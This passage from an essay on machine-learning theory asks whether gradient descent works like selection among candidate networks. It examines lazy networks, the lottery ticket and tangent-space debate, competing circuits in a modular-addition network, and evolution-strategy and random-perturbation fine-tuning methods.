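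Whether guess-and-check generalizes as well as gradient descent seems to depend on the setting. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorization, in which a model learns a matrix as a product of several others. They proved that guess-and-check can generalize worse than gradient descent, and that it generalizes worse as the model gets wider but better as it gets deeper.

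*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated how training and test accuracy vary together across the possible weight settings of binary networks. Gradient-based learning generalized better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. With enough data, steering may therefore produce much the same result as selection.

### Choosing within the tangent space

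In a lazy network, the weights barely move from their initial values, but training still reweights a large set of fixed features. Each feature is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight, taken at initialization, so a network with a million weights has a million features.

In 2021, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used this picture to revise the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin (2018) had proposed that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can train on their own to about the same accuracy as the whole network. In a stronger version, which their experiments didn't establish, training finds a subnetwork that is already good at the task and strengthens it.

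Wentworth doubted that an untrained network contains anything like a dog detector, because there are far more possible circuits than any network could hold. Wentworth proposed that the "tickets" are instead the functions in the *tangent space*, which are those the linearized network can represent. Fitting the data then means solving a system with one equation per training example and one unknown per weight. For a large network this system has many solutions, and on this account SGD picks one more or less at random.

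A network can reach a very wide range of functions by moving its weights a very short distance, but the initial weights and the data determine which solution gradient descent finds.

Pruning experiments seemed to support the stronger ticket hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues (2019) reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by choosing which weights of an untrained network to keep, without changing their values. Wentworth replied that removing weights changes what the remaining neurons compute. If every pair of neurons had many connections of different strengths, deleting connections could produce any circuit, even though the original network contained nothing useful.

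Counting bits supports this reply, because choosing which of a million weights to keep can take up to a million bits. The pruning algorithm may therefore supply most of the information that training would otherwise supply. The stronger ticket hypothesis would have better support if pruning a trained network and pruning an untrained one, by separate methods, selected nearly the same subnetwork.

The tangent-space proposal doesn't require the solution to lie along the first gradient. An early objection, based on unbalanced data, was that if 100 examples have one target output and a single example has another, the first gradient mostly reduces the majority's error, so it can't point to a solution for both. In a linear model, however, the majority's error shrinks first, and later steps correct the rest.

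A more serious objection was that these models can't learn features. A car detector would then have to exist from the start, and training on one task would leave nothing useful for the next. Wentworth questioned that interpretation. Useful features might be combinations of many neurons, and some combinations do change even if no single neuron does. Training on a first task also changes the starting point for the second, so it can affect which of the many solutions training finds.

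The critic conceded both points but argued that the resulting transfer is minimal. Suppose a lazy network learns to output 1 for photographs with eyes and −1 for the others. Starting from its trained weights helps on a second task with the same labels but hurts on one with the opposite labels, although eyes matter just as much in both. A network that had learned an eye detector could reuse it for either task, changing the sign of an output weight if the labels were reversed.

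If the tangent-space proposal is right, a network linearized at initialization should perform about as well as the full network, and its kernel should change little during training. Wentworth relied on results where kernel methods performed nearly as well as networks, mostly on fairly simple tasks. For ordinary image classifiers, the critics have better evidence, because Fort and colleagues got a much lower error when they linearized a network after a few passes through the training data than when they linearized it at initialization. Wentworth's account may still fit later training if it uses the tangent space of a partly trained network.

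### Circuits that compete inside one network

Candidates could also be circuits, or groups of connected neurons, within a single large network. Training would act on many circuits at once, and those that reduce the loss would grow while the others faded. A single weight setting would then contain many candidates, and we couldn't infer how many from the number of networks visited or the displacement of the weights.

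He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found competition of this kind in a small network with 512 hidden neurons that learned to add numbers modulo 23. A neuron's weights can be written as a sum of waves with 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron started with a random mixture of all 11 and ended training with one dominant frequency. Together, the neurons' dominant frequencies covered all 11.

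For a simplified version of the network under gradient flow, He and colleagues prove that the frequency that dominates is the one that starts with the largest magnitude and whose phases (the positions of the waves' peaks) are best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Its lead grows exponentially, so a small initial advantage is enough.

The candidate frequencies compete, but none is intrinsically better than the others, because 23 is prime and relabelling the numbers can therefore turn any frequency into any other without changing the task. The winner has a head start and could be predicted from the initial weights, so the process is as determined as the steering of a lazy network.

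The 2024 post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* accepts that many circuits form in parallel but adds that training can reach only some circuits, because each has to develop through a sequence of small changes that all lower the loss. The post compares two craters that are identical at the bottom, one isolated and the other at the end of a long valley. Far more starting points lead to the second. The number of circuits a network could represent is therefore a poor guide to how many are realistic candidates.

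An experiment could test the parallel view by identifying competing circuits early in training, predicting which one will dominate, and deleting it. If another of these circuits quickly took over the same function, that would suggest that real alternatives had been present. If the network had to develop the function from scratch, the other circuits were probably not real alternatives.

The code model offers partial evidence that such alternatives exist. Wilam found that early in the measured part of training, the set of neurons that responded most to a piece of Python changed almost completely within 50,000 to 100,000 steps. But the turnover continued after the loss stopped falling, so it doesn't look like better sets were replacing worse ones.

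### Methods with a real pool of candidates

In a 2026 online discussion, a commenter questioned whether gradient descent is a selective process. Selection normally starts with a varied population, removes some of its members and repeats, whereas gradient descent has no pool of candidates to accept or reject and no competition. Another participant replied that gradient descent resembles natural selection because both make local changes with little or no foresight. One could also regard every possible small step as a candidate and the gradient as the way to choose the best one.

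If we count possible steps in this way, gradient descent compares infinitely many candidates at each step. This is as true of a lazy network as of one whose weights move far from their initial values, so this defence of selection does not support the inference from distance.

Gradient descent uses the loss only near the path it follows, so it doesn't compare candidate networks elsewhere. Suppose we changed the loss everywhere except in a narrow tube around that path. Gradient descent from the same start, with the same data order, would still reach the same weights. A procedure that compared whole networks, including some outside the tube, could end somewhere else.

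Evolution strategies do compare candidates, because they score several randomly altered copies of a network at each step. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to fine-tune every weight in language models that have billions of them.

With a large enough population, the average move approximates the gradient, so the method differs less from gradient descent. But fine-tuning can work with very small populations. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) describes accurate gradient estimation as infeasible under these conditions and concludes that the method relies on finding good candidates. For 30 random directions and 7 billion weights, a rough calculation puts the cosine between the estimated and true gradients at about √(30 / 7 billion), or 0.00007.

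The conclusion doesn't quite follow, since even a very poor estimate can be useful if its errors cancel over many steps. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved several capable models with only two candidates to compare at each step. Pretraining appears to be different, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that it needs large populations.

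Distance is a poor guide to selection even for these methods. In the fine-tuned models discussed earlier, the large weight matrices moved as they would in a free random walk. Much of their displacement was probably noise, even though the method compared candidates at every step.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) describes an even simpler kind of selection. The method creates N versions of a pretrained model by randomly changing its weights, keeps the K that score best and combines their answers by vote. For large models, this was competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods. For small models, useful versions were so rare near the pretrained weights that finding them required a structured method such as gradient descent.

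The candidates' distance from the pretrained weights doesn't indicate how many candidates there were. When a model has billions of weights, random changes of one fixed scale all have nearly the same length, so the best of 10 candidates and the best of 10,000 would be about equally far away.

Selection may not need to change the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model untouched and added random biases to its output scores. On most reasoning tasks, this did as well as or better than changing all the weights. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection on validation data and voting. The method still chooses from a pool of candidates, but the displacement is zero.

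Demski's criteria in *Selection vs Control*, such as access to other weight settings, don't require a pool of candidates. A lazy run meets them just as well as a run that changes every feature. The commenter is right that gradient descent lacks something typical of selection, but this doesn't show that Demski misapplied the criteria.

Evidence that people use a network while it trains would count against Demski's placement. Demski notes that one would hesitate to run SGD in a live service, because it can make performance much worse for a while before improving it. If a company did so, every intermediate network would affect real users, and training would become control under the criterion that only the final output counts in selection. The weights could still follow exactly the same sequence as in an offline run, with the same displacement and path length.
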